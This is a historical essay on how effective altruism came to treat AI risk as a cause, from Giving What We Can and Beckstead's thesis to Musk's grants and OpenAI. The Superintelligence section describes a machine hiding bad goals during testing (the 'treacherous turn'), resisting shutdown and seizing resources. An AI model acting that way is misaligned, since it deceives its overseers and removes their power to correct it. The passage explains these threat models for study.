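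Giving What We Can recommended health charities, but global health and extinction risk already shared supporters before anyone had signed its pledge. Ord had been working with Bostrom since at least 2004 and was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2007, when he had the idea for the society. Bostrom helped make its first logo. Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the measures that public health researchers use to compare treatments. Matheny was also promoting Bostrom's ideas, and in 2006 he was already describing the prevention of extinction as the cheapest way for donors to save lives.

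In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started a second group to give career advice. They soon named it 80,000 Hours, after the rough number of hours in a working life. MacAskill's chapter in an early *EA Handbook*, "To Save the World, Don't Get a Job at a Charity: Go Work on Wall Street", argues that a banker who donates generously may do more good than a charity worker.

Both groups wanted to hire staff, so they planned a single charity to cover them both. They also needed a word to replace "super-hardcore do-gooder", their usual term for a member. The organisers considered "rational", "optimal", "evidence-based" and "utilitarian", among others. In December 2011 seventeen people voted on a name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill's later account, dates the vote to 3 December, while *Timeline of effective altruism* gives 5 December.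 The organisers meant the centre to be only a legal entity, but the name spread. In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and committed donor, listed eight rival names for the movement in *A Name for a Movement?*, and in February 2013 he added that "Effective Altruism" had won. The centre later shared an Oxford office building, Littlegate House, with Bostrom's institute.

### "Optimal philanthropy" in California

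The phrase had appeared years earlier among Yudkowsky's followers. In January 2003 someone called Anand wrote a page entitled "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list. Anand praised people who give $1,000 to an AIDS foundation, but thought they should prefer to use the money where it would have a larger and longer-lasting effect, even if that was less satisfying emotionally. His best examples were all work on the Singularity. There is no sign that the Oxford voters knew the page, and they could easily have come up with the phrase independently. But the page does show that supporters of the Singularity Institute were comparing its effectiveness with that of health charities six years before Giving What We Can existed.

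LessWrong readers mostly spoke of "optimal philanthropy" or "efficient charity". Luke Muehlhauser's essay for MIRI, *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), cites sixteen posts on the subject. In one, Yudkowsky advised readers to buy warm feelings ("fuzzies") and good results ("utilons") separately, since the charity that best supplies one seldom supplies the other. Another post argued that people saving up to have their bodies frozen should give the money to a cost-effective charity instead.

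Some people were involved in both effective altruism and AI risk. In 2010, Dario Amodei explained his choice of charity to GiveWell's readers in *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, and in 2011 he joined Karnofsky's telephone call with Jaan Tallinn. In the summer of 2013, Leverage Research, a Californian group that hoped to enlarge the movement, held an Effective Altruism Summit. GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours took part, as did MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality.

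### Beckstead's thesis

The most careful attempt to connect the two causes came from Nick Beckstead, who had defended existential risk charities against Karnofsky in 2010. Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at GiveWell. He was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and in 2013 he joined the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, argued roughly as follows:

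1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things people could do now would be expected to change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the second and third steps are right, what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the course our descendants will follow over that time.

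Making the future a millionth better in expectation would be enough for the third step. That is a hundred times the reduction in risk Bostrom used in his 2013 example.

Beckstead argued from the length of the future to its value without assuming the total view. He divided history into long periods and made four weaker assumptions. The first is that a period in which people live good lives makes history better than an empty period would. The second is that how much it adds does not depend on what happens in other periods. The third is that it does not matter when the period comes, and the fourth is that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill describe these as somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom's. By then the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority was known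 as longtermism.

Person-affecting views conflict with the first assumption, and Beckstead spent a chapter on them. He asked readers to choose between a programme that protects toddlers alive today from a disease and one that will protect a greater number of toddlers, not yet born, a few years from now. Hardly anyone thinks the first is better merely because its beneficiaries already exist. This is a good objection to views that give future people a little weight. Only a strict view, which gives them none, would defeat his argument, and he rejected it because it implies that extinction matters only for its effects on people already alive. That implication is less damaging than it sounds, because the only ending a strict view would not count as bad is a painless one, such as people freely ceasing to have children, and some readers will not think that bad either.

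Beckstead argued against the intuition that further good centuries matter less once there have been enough of them. He imagined that world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence for the sake of future generations, then learn that a vast and happy civilisation once lived in an unreachable region of space. It would be odd to cancel the project because the universe had already contained plenty of happiness. He suspected that the intuition comes from a common bias. In an experiment he described to Muehlhauser in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, people preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving the same number in a camp of 250,000.

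Beckstead had the most trouble with the assumption about expected value. Combined with the others, it leads to what he called fanaticism, in which any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats any chance of a finite one. People can avoid this by putting a ceiling on how good outcomes can be, but then they must refuse tiny risks even for enormous gains. Or they can rank their options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Beckstead found all three intolerable and had no solution. He recommended that people go on using their inconsistent principles "tastefully" and ignore the most far-fetched possibilities. But in 2010 Karnofsky had questioned whether a gift to an AI institute was itself far-fetched, and a donor who lacks Beckstead's confidence in such institutes can't answer that question by taste.

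The thesis gave MIRI less support than its title suggests. Beckstead thought existential risk was potentially the most attractive target, but that people might also improve the far future by teaching their children slightly better values or writing a better constitution. He did not try to work out which risks were the largest. He also did not know how far the "ripple effects" of ordinary good deeds extend, as when a child cured of blindness earns more and so helps other people, who help others in turn.

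Workers in rich countries produce and invent more, so saving their lives has larger ripple effects. For this reason, he now found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, though it usually costs vastly more. Most poverty donors would dislike this conclusion, and to accept the thesis they would have to change their reasons for helping the poor considerably.

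### From the far future to Friendly AI

In June 2013, Muehlhauser wrote in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* that superintelligence was probably inevitable, and that once it existed, the goals its designers had given it would override every other influence on the future. He compared humanity's position to launching a probe towards solar systems that will soon be out of reach. People on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what is in the probe.

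Beckstead suggested a more formal version of the argument to Muehlhauser, without necessarily endorsing it. Its premises are that the future of humanity is, to a first approximation, all that matters; that this future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else; and that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence develop well. Muehlhauser, whose institute existed to do that research, called the last premise the most dubious and the least explored. He named better forecasting, better science in general and the growth of effective altruism as possible rivals to Friendly AI research.

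A month later, after the Summit, he published *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*. He put poverty first, as the largest and most visible area. The others were "meta" work such as recruiting and advising members, the far future, and animal suffering. Readers had to accept much less this time, only that people who cared about strangers and tried to do as much good as possible might reasonably choose different causes and ought to cooperate.

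Donors who buy malaria nets already believe that they should help people however far away they live, and that results should decide where money goes. To accept Beckstead's and Muehlhauser's case for giving to MIRI instead, they would also have to believe that the lives of people who may never exist matter a great deal, that an unlikely success should be valued by its expected value, that AI will shape the future more than anything else, and that MIRI's mathematics will help. Donors could accept the first two of these additional beliefs and still buy nets. Karnofsky and Paul Christiano argued that reducing poverty or strengthening the movement might do more for the far future than trying to influence it directly. Muehlhauser gave the example of curing iodine deficiency in India, which might produce thousands of extra first-rate thinkers two generations later, though he considered this unlikely.

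### A weekend at Google

The disagreement became public at the Effective Altruism Global conference, held at Google's offices in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015, where Kaufman spoke for the poverty side. *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), the written version of his talk, pointed out that Britain's health service will pay about $50,000 for a year of healthy life, whereas GiveWell's very rough estimate for deworming was $75. GiveWell estimated that malaria nets saved a life for about $2,300, while American environmental regulators would spend up to $9.1 million to save one, nearly 4,000 times as much.

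Kaufman agreed that few people were working on AI risk and that this counted in the cause's favour, but he objected that they could not find out whether they were succeeding. People improve at a task when their mistakes have consequences they notice. Researchers can guess which properties a safe AI will need and prove theorems about them, and other mathematicians may admire the proofs. But if the guess is wrong, "Everything will still seem like it's going well". The research may still be useful, but a donor has no way to tell good work from bad. Karnofsky had made much the same complaint in 2011.

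Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had often written favourably about effective altruism, was also there. His report for Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), described a movement that was very white, very male and full of people from the technology industry. Several of them told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI. He wrote that computer science graduates had persuaded one another that "the best way to save the world is to do computer science research".

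They justified this with the size of the future. In a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reprinted, Matthews explained that about 108 billion people have lived so far, and that if humanity lasts another 50 million years, these will be 0.0036% of everyone who ever lives. When he doubted that anybody could reduce the risk, people commonly replied that even an infinitesimal chance of protecting 10⁵² future lives outweighs anything poverty reduction can achieve. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) preserves that exchange. Matthews objected that such probabilities are simply made up. Suppose that $1,000 for MIRI lowers the risk by one of two amounts:

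- 10⁻¹⁷ × 10⁵² lives = 10³⁵ lives saved
- 10⁻⁶⁵ × 10⁵² lives = 10⁻¹³ lives saved

Matthews argued that nobody understands AI well enough to say which figure is right. As it stands, this argument doesn't show that malaria nets are the better donation. A donor who gives the first figure a one in a billion chance of being correct should still expect the gift to save 10²⁶ lives. And 10⁻⁶⁵ is smaller than the chance of winning eight lotteries in a row at odds of one in 100 million each, so a donor who accepts that figure must be extraordinarily certain that MIRI will fail. Matthews's stronger objection, similar to one Karnofsky made in 2010, was that the same logic could defend just about anything.

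Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Oxford, criticized the movement on different grounds in "Effective Altruism and Its Critics" (2016), which is mostly about poverty. Gabriel thought that seeking the most benefit per dollar could neglect equality and rights, since it can mean passing over the very poorest, who are often the hardest to reach. He also thought that a preference for measurable results led effective altruists to overlook political change. The first criticism applies more strongly to AI research, which does nothing in particular for the worst off. The second conflicts with Kaufman's argument, because anyone who wants donors to pay for political reform that no trial can measure can't reject AI research just because its results can't be measured.

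### Replies without tiny probabilities

Staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism answered Matthews in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They said that members who worked on AI were a minority, and that just before the AI panel the conference had heard from a Google executive who directed $100 million a year to education, development and renewable energy. They called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of the poor, and said that reducing poverty has lasting effects of its own. One member, who had missed the conference, was not reassured and complained that some organisations used poverty as bait to recruit people whom they then steered towards existential risk.

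MIRI disowned the argument Matthews had heard. MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) said that its staff considered a catastrophe highly probable if AI research continued on its present course, and that they would turn to other projects if they thought one very unlikely. They did not want donations "just in case". The confusion came partly from Bostrom, who had told the conference that people had a "low" probability of making a difference. He later explained that he meant the chance that any one person in the audience would save the world. He compared the work to volunteering in a presidential election, much as Beckstead had compared donating to voting in one.

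MIRI's reply also affects whether a donor must count unborn people to justify funding AI work. Suppose that the risk from AI is 10%, and count only the 7.3 billion people alive in 2015. At Kaufman's figure, $1 billion spent on malaria nets saves about 430,000 lives. To save as many in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI would have to remove about 0.06% of the risk, lowering it from 10% to 9.994%. If the risk is only 0.1%, the same money would have to remove about 6% of it.

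A donor can therefore reject Beckstead's thesis entirely and still have a reason to pay for work on AI. Karnofsky was more comfortable with this kind of case. In *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he told the other two that the right thing to be interested in was global catastrophic risks, which include disasters most people would survive. But the simpler argument depends on the 10%, for which MIRI had no measurements, and on money being able to reduce it. Kaufman's question about feedback applies to that second claim as much as before.

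Both of the conference's sceptics later had second thoughts. Kaufman wrote in *Revisiting Why Global Poverty* (2022) that he was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk. Matthews reconsidered the early doubts about AI in his essay *The AI people have been right a lot* (April 2026).

### Argument or acquaintance

*Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism* suggests that the alliance formed partly through existing ties between its groups. Muehlhauser considered adding the environment as a fifth area but decided against it. He knew of few effective altruists who thought it the most important cause, and the groups on his list, unlike environmental ones, "tend to have influenced each other". Environmentalists had not spent the previous decade in conversation with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Yet Beckstead's reasoning covers climate change too, since it also threatens future generations. Governments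 and charities were already spending far more on it than on AI, which is a fair reason to rank it lower but a poor one to leave it out.

The people in this discussion had been in close contact. Bostrom and Ord commented on Beckstead's thesis, and MacAskill read every chapter. Muehlhauser left MIRI in June 2015 to research nutrition science and other subjects for Open Philanthropy.

Acquaintance alone was not enough to persuade people. GiveWell's staff had known the Singularity Institute since 2010 and still advised donors against it, and Kaufman moved in the same circles but did not change his mind in 2015. The argument about future people naturally appealed to anyone Singer had convinced that physical distance is morally irrelevant, because it treats distance in time the same way. Singer wrote the essay "Preventing Human Extinction" with Beckstead and a donor, Matt Wage, and the *EA Handbook*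 printed it alongside GiveWell's advice on helping people overseas.

Argument probably did the most to make extinction a respectable cause among people who had started by funding malaria nets. It explains less well why they put AI ahead of other possible catastrophes, since MIRI's own director had the least confidence in the premise that singled out its research. Years of contact with MIRI and Bostrom's institute seem to have mattered more to that choice. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff also credit the field's later rise to its close relationship with major donors. Thiel and Tallinn had kept MIRI going long enough to join the alliance, but the foundation money that made AI one of effective altruism's largest causes arrived only after the alliance formed.

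## New institutes, Superintelligence and Elon Musk's gift, 2012 to 2015

Effective altruists brought donors to the movement, but in 2012 few computer science professors were interested in it. By the end of 2015, many of the best-known AI researchers had signed a public letter about keeping AI beneficial. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had given $10 million for research on the subject and joined other donors in promising $1 billion to a new laboratory.

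### Two institutes, two Cambridges

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up the Bertrand Russell chair at Cambridge, shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. Price (2013) recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that he had never met anyone from the software business who worried so much about AI, and that he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, who had written *Our Final Century*. In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that the three men were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, to study technologies that might pose "extinction-level" dangers.

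Price had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's pessimism, but his own argument did not depend on one. He reasoned that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, because the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on roughly 1,000 calories a day. That intelligence lets people control their surroundings, and machines, which face different limits, might one day do so far better. Price saw no compelling reason to think people would fare well if that happened. He noted that gorillas are dying out although humans bear them no ill will. Anyone who thinks machines must stop short of human abilities would have to name the step between fish and people that no machine could take. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show when such machines will arrive or what a research centre could do about them.

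Price also argued that the subject's reputation was itself a danger, because serious people avoid studying a risk that sounds like science fiction, whether or not it is real. Cambridge could give the subject "academic respectability", and the founders offered donors much the same thing. Their June 2012 statement, reproduced in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, proposed to steer a small part of the university's intellectual resources and reputation towards securing humanity's future. They gave no estimate of lives saved per dollar. Price borrowed Tallinn's comparison with a seat belt, which is worth wearing even though a crash is unlikely and the belt may not help. But someone who wears a seat belt gives up almost nothing, whereas a donor to the centre gives up whatever else the money could have done.

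The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had no premises or long-term funding when Cambridge announced it. Tallinn paid to get it started. Victoria Elenowitz, an investor, and Matt Wage, an effective altruist who worked in finance, donated later. The centre and Bostrom's institute asked the European Research Council to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". According to the centre, the council ranked the proposal highly but rejected it in the final round.

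In March 2014 Tallinn helped found another institute, the Future of Life Institute, around the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* lists the other founders as the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute's mission statement included the phrases "safeguarding life" and "optimistic visions of the future".

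Tegmark wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) that people had learned to handle fire by making mistakes, but that with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI it is better to plan ahead. He also assured donors that their money went into "impact, not administration", because almost everyone at the institute worked unpaid. The institute spent nothing on fundraising that year. Effective altruists had spent years telling donors that low overheads reveal little about what a charity achieves. Open Philanthropy liked the institute but considered its reliance on volunteers somewhat risky.

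### The argument of "Superintelligence"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, gave the new institutes a long, careful statement of the danger. It starts with surveys of researchers, whose median estimates gave machines a 10% chance of matching people at most jobs by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Bostrom distrusted such forecasts and used them only to show that the question already deserved attention.

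He next asked how quickly a machine would go from human-level ability to superintelligence, and proposed a simple relation:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the machine ÷ difficulty of improving it

If the machine does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence then doubles at regular intervals if the difficulty stays the same. If the difficulty rises as fast as the effort, the machine improves by the same amount each year, and there is no explosion. Bostrom thought the change was unlikely to take decades. If it took days or months, the leading project might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from controlling the world. Robin Hanson had doubted this step in 2008.

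Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have the sole goal of making paperclips. His "instrumental convergence" thesis holds that staying switched on, keeping its present goals and acquiring resources would usually help a machine achieve its goals, whatever they are. The paperclip maker therefore has reason to resist its owners and turn the Earth, including its people, into a factory. Limiting the goal to a million paperclips doesn't solve this because, as Burden et al. explain, the machine can never be quite certain that it has made a million, so it has reason to keep building more equipment to recount them.

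Testing might not reveal that a machine has bad goals. While people can still switch it off, the machine has a reason to behave well, and it will turn on them only when it is strong enough to win. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". People therefore have to limit what the machine can do or get its goals right beforehand, and he expected limits to fail eventually.

An off switch is hard to design for a machine that pursues a fixed goal. Nate Soares of MIRI and three colleagues examined the problem mathematically. If the machine values carrying on more than being switched off, it will resist, and if it prefers being switched off, it will provoke people into pressing the button. Burden et al. report that making it indifferent fails too, because it then gains by taking large risks and forcing a shutdown whenever they turn out badly.

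Bostrom concluded that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, and that people should solve the problem of control before one begins. His argument depends on every one of its steps, and he wrote in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong. Burden et al. question the assumption that a superintelligence would single-mindedly maximise anything. People don't, and they are the most generally intelligent beings known. If capable machines turn out to have goals as muddled as ours, they won't behave like the paperclip maximiser, though they could still be dangerous.

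### Praise from billionaires, doubts from researchers

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates also praised the book. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* notes that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook, had similar worries about machines with badly chosen goals. His support mattered because outsiders could easily dismiss the rest of the movement. Campos and Schiff point out that only a minority of people at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems.

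Other AI researchers rejected the argument. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection is about timing, and it is weaker if the problem might take decades to solve.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made more specific objections in a review for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power, and he thought Bostrom had exaggerated how hard it is to give a machine acceptable values. He suggested choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. A superintelligence could work out what that meant by reading their biographies. Davis's proposal assumes that the machine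 would care about the instruction, which Bostrom saw as the difficult part. That assumption looks less naive now than it did to Bostrom's supporters at the time, because the chatbots of the 2020s usually do follow instructions in plain English.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within ten years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. He published the results under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. But he had asked when it would arrive, and someone who expects it in forty years can still think it dangerous. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that the risk comes from the "unpredictability and potential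 irreversibility" of releasing something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, as quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

### Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute brought the two sides together in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Seventy-nine people attended, including AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, Bostrom and Musk. Tallinn paid for the whole event. The institute spent about 5% of its $2.9 million budget that year on conferences, mostly this one, so it cannot have cost much more than $145,000.

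Soon afterwards the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It says that AI could bring huge benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and recommends research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. An attached list of research topics ranges from jobs and the law to keeping control of very advanced machines. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports more than 70 signatories on 11 January, including all three founders of DeepMind. By the end of the year there were over 8,600.

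Cambridge had spoken of "extinction-level" risks only two years earlier. The letter's milder wording let in signatories who would never have endorsed the older language. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three leading figures in deep learning, all signed. So did Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and the foundation put language similar to the letter's into a call for research proposals.

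In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, gave Cambridge £10 million for a ten-year Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Price would direct. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* that staff at the existential risk centre had developed the proposal, but that the new centre would have a broader remit, including nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. Much the same people had failed to get European money for a "science of existential risk". The change of language probably helped, but it may not explain the different outcomes, because the two funders had different aims.

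The drawback was that a signature no longer showed much about what the signatory believed. Etzioni and Yudkowsky both signed the letter, as did LeCun, who later became one of the best-known opponents of the idea that AI threatens human survival. A donor could take the list as evidence that leading researchers wanted AI to be reliable, but not that they feared extinction, which was the reason for ranking the cause above malaria nets. The institute now played down the more frightening stories. When it announced its grants in July, as a *Terminator* film opened, Tegmark said the film's scenario distracted people from the real issues.

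### What $10 million bought

Musk announced his gift on 15 January 2015. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". The institute says this agreement moved him to give. The letter gave him researchers to fund, but the agreement can't have been his whole reason, since he had compared AI with nuclear weapons five months earlier and already advised the Cambridge centre.

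The institute planned to award $6 million in a first competition. About 300 researchers and teams asked for a total of $105 million, and 37 of them received grants. The grants on the institute's list add up to about $6.7 million, although its annual report gives $7.1 million. A selection shows how widely the subjects varied:

| Recipient | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A centre for research on AI strategy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
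| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Aligning machines with human values | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | AI threats to the financial system | $200,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning skills for AI researchers | $111,757 |
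| Michael Webb, Stanford | The economic transition to AI | $76,318 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Machines that act as a human overseer would have wanted | $50,000 |

Some of the technical projects addressed versions of Bostrom's problem that researchers could study in existing systems. Owain Evans at Oxford wanted programs to infer people's values from their choices. Existing methods assumed that people choose perfectly, so a program watching someone put off a task might conclude that the person did not care about it. Evans planned to allow for such lapses. Thomas Dietterich, the president of the AI society whose fellows Etzioni later surveyed, proposed systems that notice when they encounter something their designers did not anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask for help. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also describes projects much closer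 to the movement's original concerns. Seth Baum, for example, planned to map the ways people might build superintelligence and estimate which precautions would help most.

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought Musk's money would not cover all the good proposals. Musk's terms also required the institute to spend $2 million in each of three years, which made it hard to use the full sum on shorter projects. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, helped review the applications. There was some friction because the institute wanted Open Philanthropy's money as well as its advice, and because its estimate of how many strong proposals it had received turned out to be too high.

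Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated what the funder's own gift had added. About eight of the 37 projects had ranked too low to be funded without it, which works out to roughly $148,000 per extra project. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well. Across the whole programme, researchers had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and taken part in 87 workshops. But another eight grants had gone to effective altruists who might well have done similar work anyway.

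This is a more honest attempt to measure a marginal donation than Salamon's eight lives per dollar, but it measures research activity, not whether anyone is safer. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers would relabel their existing work as "safety" without changing it, which the letter's broad wording made easier. Open Philanthropy's staff noticed that deep learning was under-represented among the winners. They suspected that applicants from leading laboratories had withdrawn after the institute advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. This was probably the competition's most serious gap, because deep learning later produced the chatbots and agents that made AI risk a public issue.

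### OpenAI

On 11 December 2015, Musk, a group of researchers and the start-up investor Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that would try to build advanced AI for everyone's benefit. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the January letter as a researcher at Google, became its research director. The founders promised to publish their work and said that having no investors to repay would let them put humanity's interests first. Fortune (2020) describes the laboratory as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, and lists Tallinn among OpenAI's early backers.

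Altman had made the case for it to Musk in an email that May, which became public when Musk later sued OpenAI. He thought that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2001 against giving up dangerous technologies.

The announcement said that donors, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing business, had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Musk had argued in an email, which OpenAI published in 2024, that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless", and had offered to cover whatever others did not provide. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more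 than $90 million from everyone else, including $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2017. The total of about $135 million was less than a seventh of the pledge, but about twenty times what the Future of Life Institute had just divided among 37 teams.

Some people in the movement thought OpenAI would make the danger worse. Within a week of its announcement, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular with LessWrong readers, published "Should AI Be Open?". He imagined a careful scientist and a reckless one with access to the same research, and argued that the reckless one would finish first because the careful one would stop to make the machine safe. He thought sharing research would prevent any one company from becoming too powerful if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but would help the reckless scientist win if AI improved suddenly and was hard to control.

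Ben Hoffman, another blogger close to the movement, made the objection about speed in a 2017 post, "OpenAI makes humanity less safe". He argued that if researchers can do useful safety work before powerful AI exists, a rich new laboratory competing with Google leaves them less time to do it. Yudkowsky later wrote that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a developing spirit of cooperation and turned the subject into a contest over who would own the technology.

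The best defense of OpenAI is that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and will have more influence inside a leading laboratory than outside it. Karnofsky had made the first of these points in 2012. Campos and Schiff list the attempt to advance AI and make it safe at the same time among the movement's lasting tensions. A donor who accepts Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed would give almost no weight to getting the benefits of AI a few years sooner, so OpenAI could be justified only if it lowered the risk. In 2015, nobody could show whether it would lower the risk or raise it. Amodei, who had warned Tallinn in 2011 that attempts to help might backfire, joined OpenAI in 2016.

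## Ranking AI against poverty, animal suffering, pandemics and climate change

Jason Matheny, who had introduced Toby Ord to the cost-effectiveness figures used in public health, applied the same kind of arithmetic to human extinction. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated what a year of human life would cost if people bought it by defending the Earth against asteroids. He imagined a $20 billion system that would halve a one in a million chance of a fatal impact this century. He supposed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with a population of 10 billion:

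- Future at stake: 10 billion people × 1.6 million years = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life
- Expected gain: 1.6 × 10¹⁶ × 1/1,000,000 × 50% = 8 billion years of life
- Cost: $20 billion ÷ 8 billion = $2.50 per year of life

A health charity that saves a small child for $5,000 buys a year of life for about $100. The asteroid system looks about forty times better, but almost all of its value lies in the distant future. If humanity has only 1,000 years left, the system's price per year of life rises to $4,000. For a donor who counts only the 6.6 billion people alive in 2007, with an average of 40 years left each, the price is about $150,000, which makes the health charity a much better buy.

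*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* summarises Alexandrie and Eden's objection that estimates like Matheny's count future generations when valuing extinction prevention but not when valuing other ways of saving lives. A child saved from malaria may have children and grandchildren too. If the size of each generation depends on the size of the last, saving one person in a thousand adds roughly a thousandth as many future people as saving everybody. The objection is weaker if food or space limits the population, because other people's descendants would then replace those of anyone who died.

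Matheny's estimate also shows how quickly a good opportunity can disappear. Before astronomers began searching systematically for large asteroids, the estimated chance of an extinction-level impact was about one in 200 million a year. Big Think reports that they have now found more than 98% of the asteroids big enough to threaten extinction, and that the chance is below one in 15 billion a year. At that risk, Matheny's hypothetical system would cost at least $375 per year of life saved.

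People who wanted to rank AI against other causes needed a method that could work with guesses, because nobody has records for AI comparable to the craters and telescope observations that show roughly how often large asteroids strike.

### Three ratios

Holden Karnofsky had proposed around 2013 that GiveWell compare causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Open Philanthropy later chose its causes by these criteria. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute turned them into a formula, which 80,000 Hours, the careers charity, adopted. *Against neglectedness*, an essay that criticises the result, sets out the three parts:

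- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

A donor wants to know the value of a marginal donation, which is the good done per extra dollar. People who cannot estimate this directly may still be able to say how much better the world would be without the problem, what share of the problem would go away if spending doubled, and how much others already spend. An extra $1 million increases spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million, but by only 0.025% in one that has $4 billion. When the three factors based on these estimates are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the value of a marginal donation.

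Suppose malaria kills 600,000 people a year, the world spends $4 billion a year fighting it, and doubling that spending would prevent half the deaths. Suppose also that AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the world spends $10 million a year on reducing that risk, and doubling the spending would cut the risk by 1%. 80,000 Hours used similar figures for AI in 2017.

| | Malaria | AI |
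|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved by solving the whole problem | 600,000 | 800 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 50% | 1% |
| Present spending | $4 billion | $10 million |
| Lives saved by doubling the spending | 300,000 | 8 million |
| Cost per life | $13,300 | $1.25 |

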